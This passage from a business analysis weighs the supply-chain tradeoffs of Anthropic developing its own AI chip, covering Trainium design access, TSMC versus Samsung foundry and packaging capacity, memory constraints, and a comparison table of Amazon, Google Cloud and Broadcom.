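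Losing early access to Trainium's design would do Anthropic more harm. If Amazon stopped sharing its plans, Anthropic could not start tuning Claude for each new generation as early. If Claude ran 5 per cent less efficiently on a million Trainium chips as a result, the loss would equal 50,000 of them. That is a quarter of the number in the rumoured first run of Anthropic's own chip, though the two kinds of chip would not be equally powerful.

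This would hurt Amazon too, because Claude would become more expensive to run on AWS, and Amazon has already agreed to supply Trainium to OpenAI despite that company's own chip. Amazon is therefore more likely to limit which Anthropic engineers see its plans than to stop sharing them. Anthropic could reduce the risk by keeping its Trainium specialists and its chip designers in separate teams from the start, though the two groups would then share less with each other.

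### Competition for foundry and memory capacity

If TSMC made Anthropic's chip, the chip would need advanced wafers and packaging that TSMC could otherwise use for TPUs and Trainium, including those meant for Anthropic. Since a new chip does not create new factories, Anthropic might then receive more of its own chips but fewer TPUs and Trainium chips.

The main argument for Samsung is that TSMC may not have enough capacity. In July, TechNews' *台積電產能滿載效應浮現，三星傳搶下 Anthropic AI 晶片代工* (2026) reported analysts' view that TSMC's advanced production was still full and that some AI chip companies were starting to look for a second manufacturer. Samsung also has a reason to offer good terms. The sources cited by Zafar expected Anthropic's order to help Samsung's foundry business return to growth and reverse a deficit.

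Samsung could relieve a shortage of packaging as well as wafers. Packaging usually puts an accelerator and its memory side by side on a thin layer that carries thousands of connections between them, and TSMC packages many of the world's AI chips this way. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Anthropic's chip will use Samsung's equivalent, I-Cube. If so, Anthropic would not need TSMC for either the wafers or the packaging.

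Memory constraints are harder to avoid. Each chip in the rumoured design has 192 or 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 192 in an Ironwood TPU, so the memory for 200,000 of Anthropic's chips would be enough for 200,000 to 300,000 Ironwoods. Making the chip at Samsung would increase the world's supply of accelerators if wafers or packaging are the bottleneck, but if memory is, Anthropic's chips would largely displace other accelerators.

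Samsung also makes memory, and it may favour memory customers who use its foundry. According to an October headline on Design & Reuse, Samsung was asking AMD for foundry orders in return for memory. Anthropic might get higher priority for memory if it also used Samsung's foundry. It might also find the older HBM3E easier to buy in 2028 or 2029, when rivals will have moved to newer types, although memory makers may have converted some HBM3E production lines to those types by then.

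Anthropic would probably have to share Samsung's factories with Google's TPUs and perhaps with OpenAI's next chips. SiliconANGLE notes that Samsung has a much smaller share of the contract chipmaking market than TSMC. Using a newer manufacturing process would also add to the risk of a new team's first chip. If Broadcom is the design partner and the wafers it has already secured are at TSMC, Anthropic may also lose some of the benefit of that supply.

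Using Samsung would therefore probably free Anthropic from TSMC's limits on wafers and packaging, but not from the memory shortage, and it would raise the risk of delay. In the example above, a six-month delay would raise the break-even point from $2.5 billion to $4 billion, which is still less than half of what the first run might replace. On cost alone, the tradeoff looks reasonable if Samsung's process works well enough to keep the chips cheap.

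### The main suppliers compared

Broadcom has the most at stake in Anthropic's choices because it might win a design contract and it guarantees some of Anthropic's debt. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, of which Broadcom backs roughly $30 billion. Campbell and Pau, writing for The Information, called the first of these guarantees a risky way to boost demand, because Broadcom has less money than Nvidia.

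The table leaves out Microsoft because its own accelerators are not among Claude's main platforms. The Broadcom figure is the five-year TPU lease, which may include payments to other partners.

| | Amazon | Google Cloud | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sum | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $125.2 billion in lease payments, excluding interest |
| End date | April 2036 | July 2033 | Five years after each delivery; late 2031 for the first racks |
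| Anthropic's influence on the design | Strong: almost daily contact with Trainium's designers | Limited: Google designs TPUs alongside Gemini | Little on the TPU; potentially strong if Broadcom works on Anthropic's chip |
| Exposure to an in-house chip | Low: a long minimum, other buyers and a large stake in Anthropic | Moderate: the cost of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 is still open | High if Anthropic chooses another design partner, low if it chooses Broadcom |
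| Public response since 5 August 2026 | No known comment on the chip | No known comment on the chip | No direct comment; Hock Tan said in September that Anthropic and OpenAI want cost-optimised chips |
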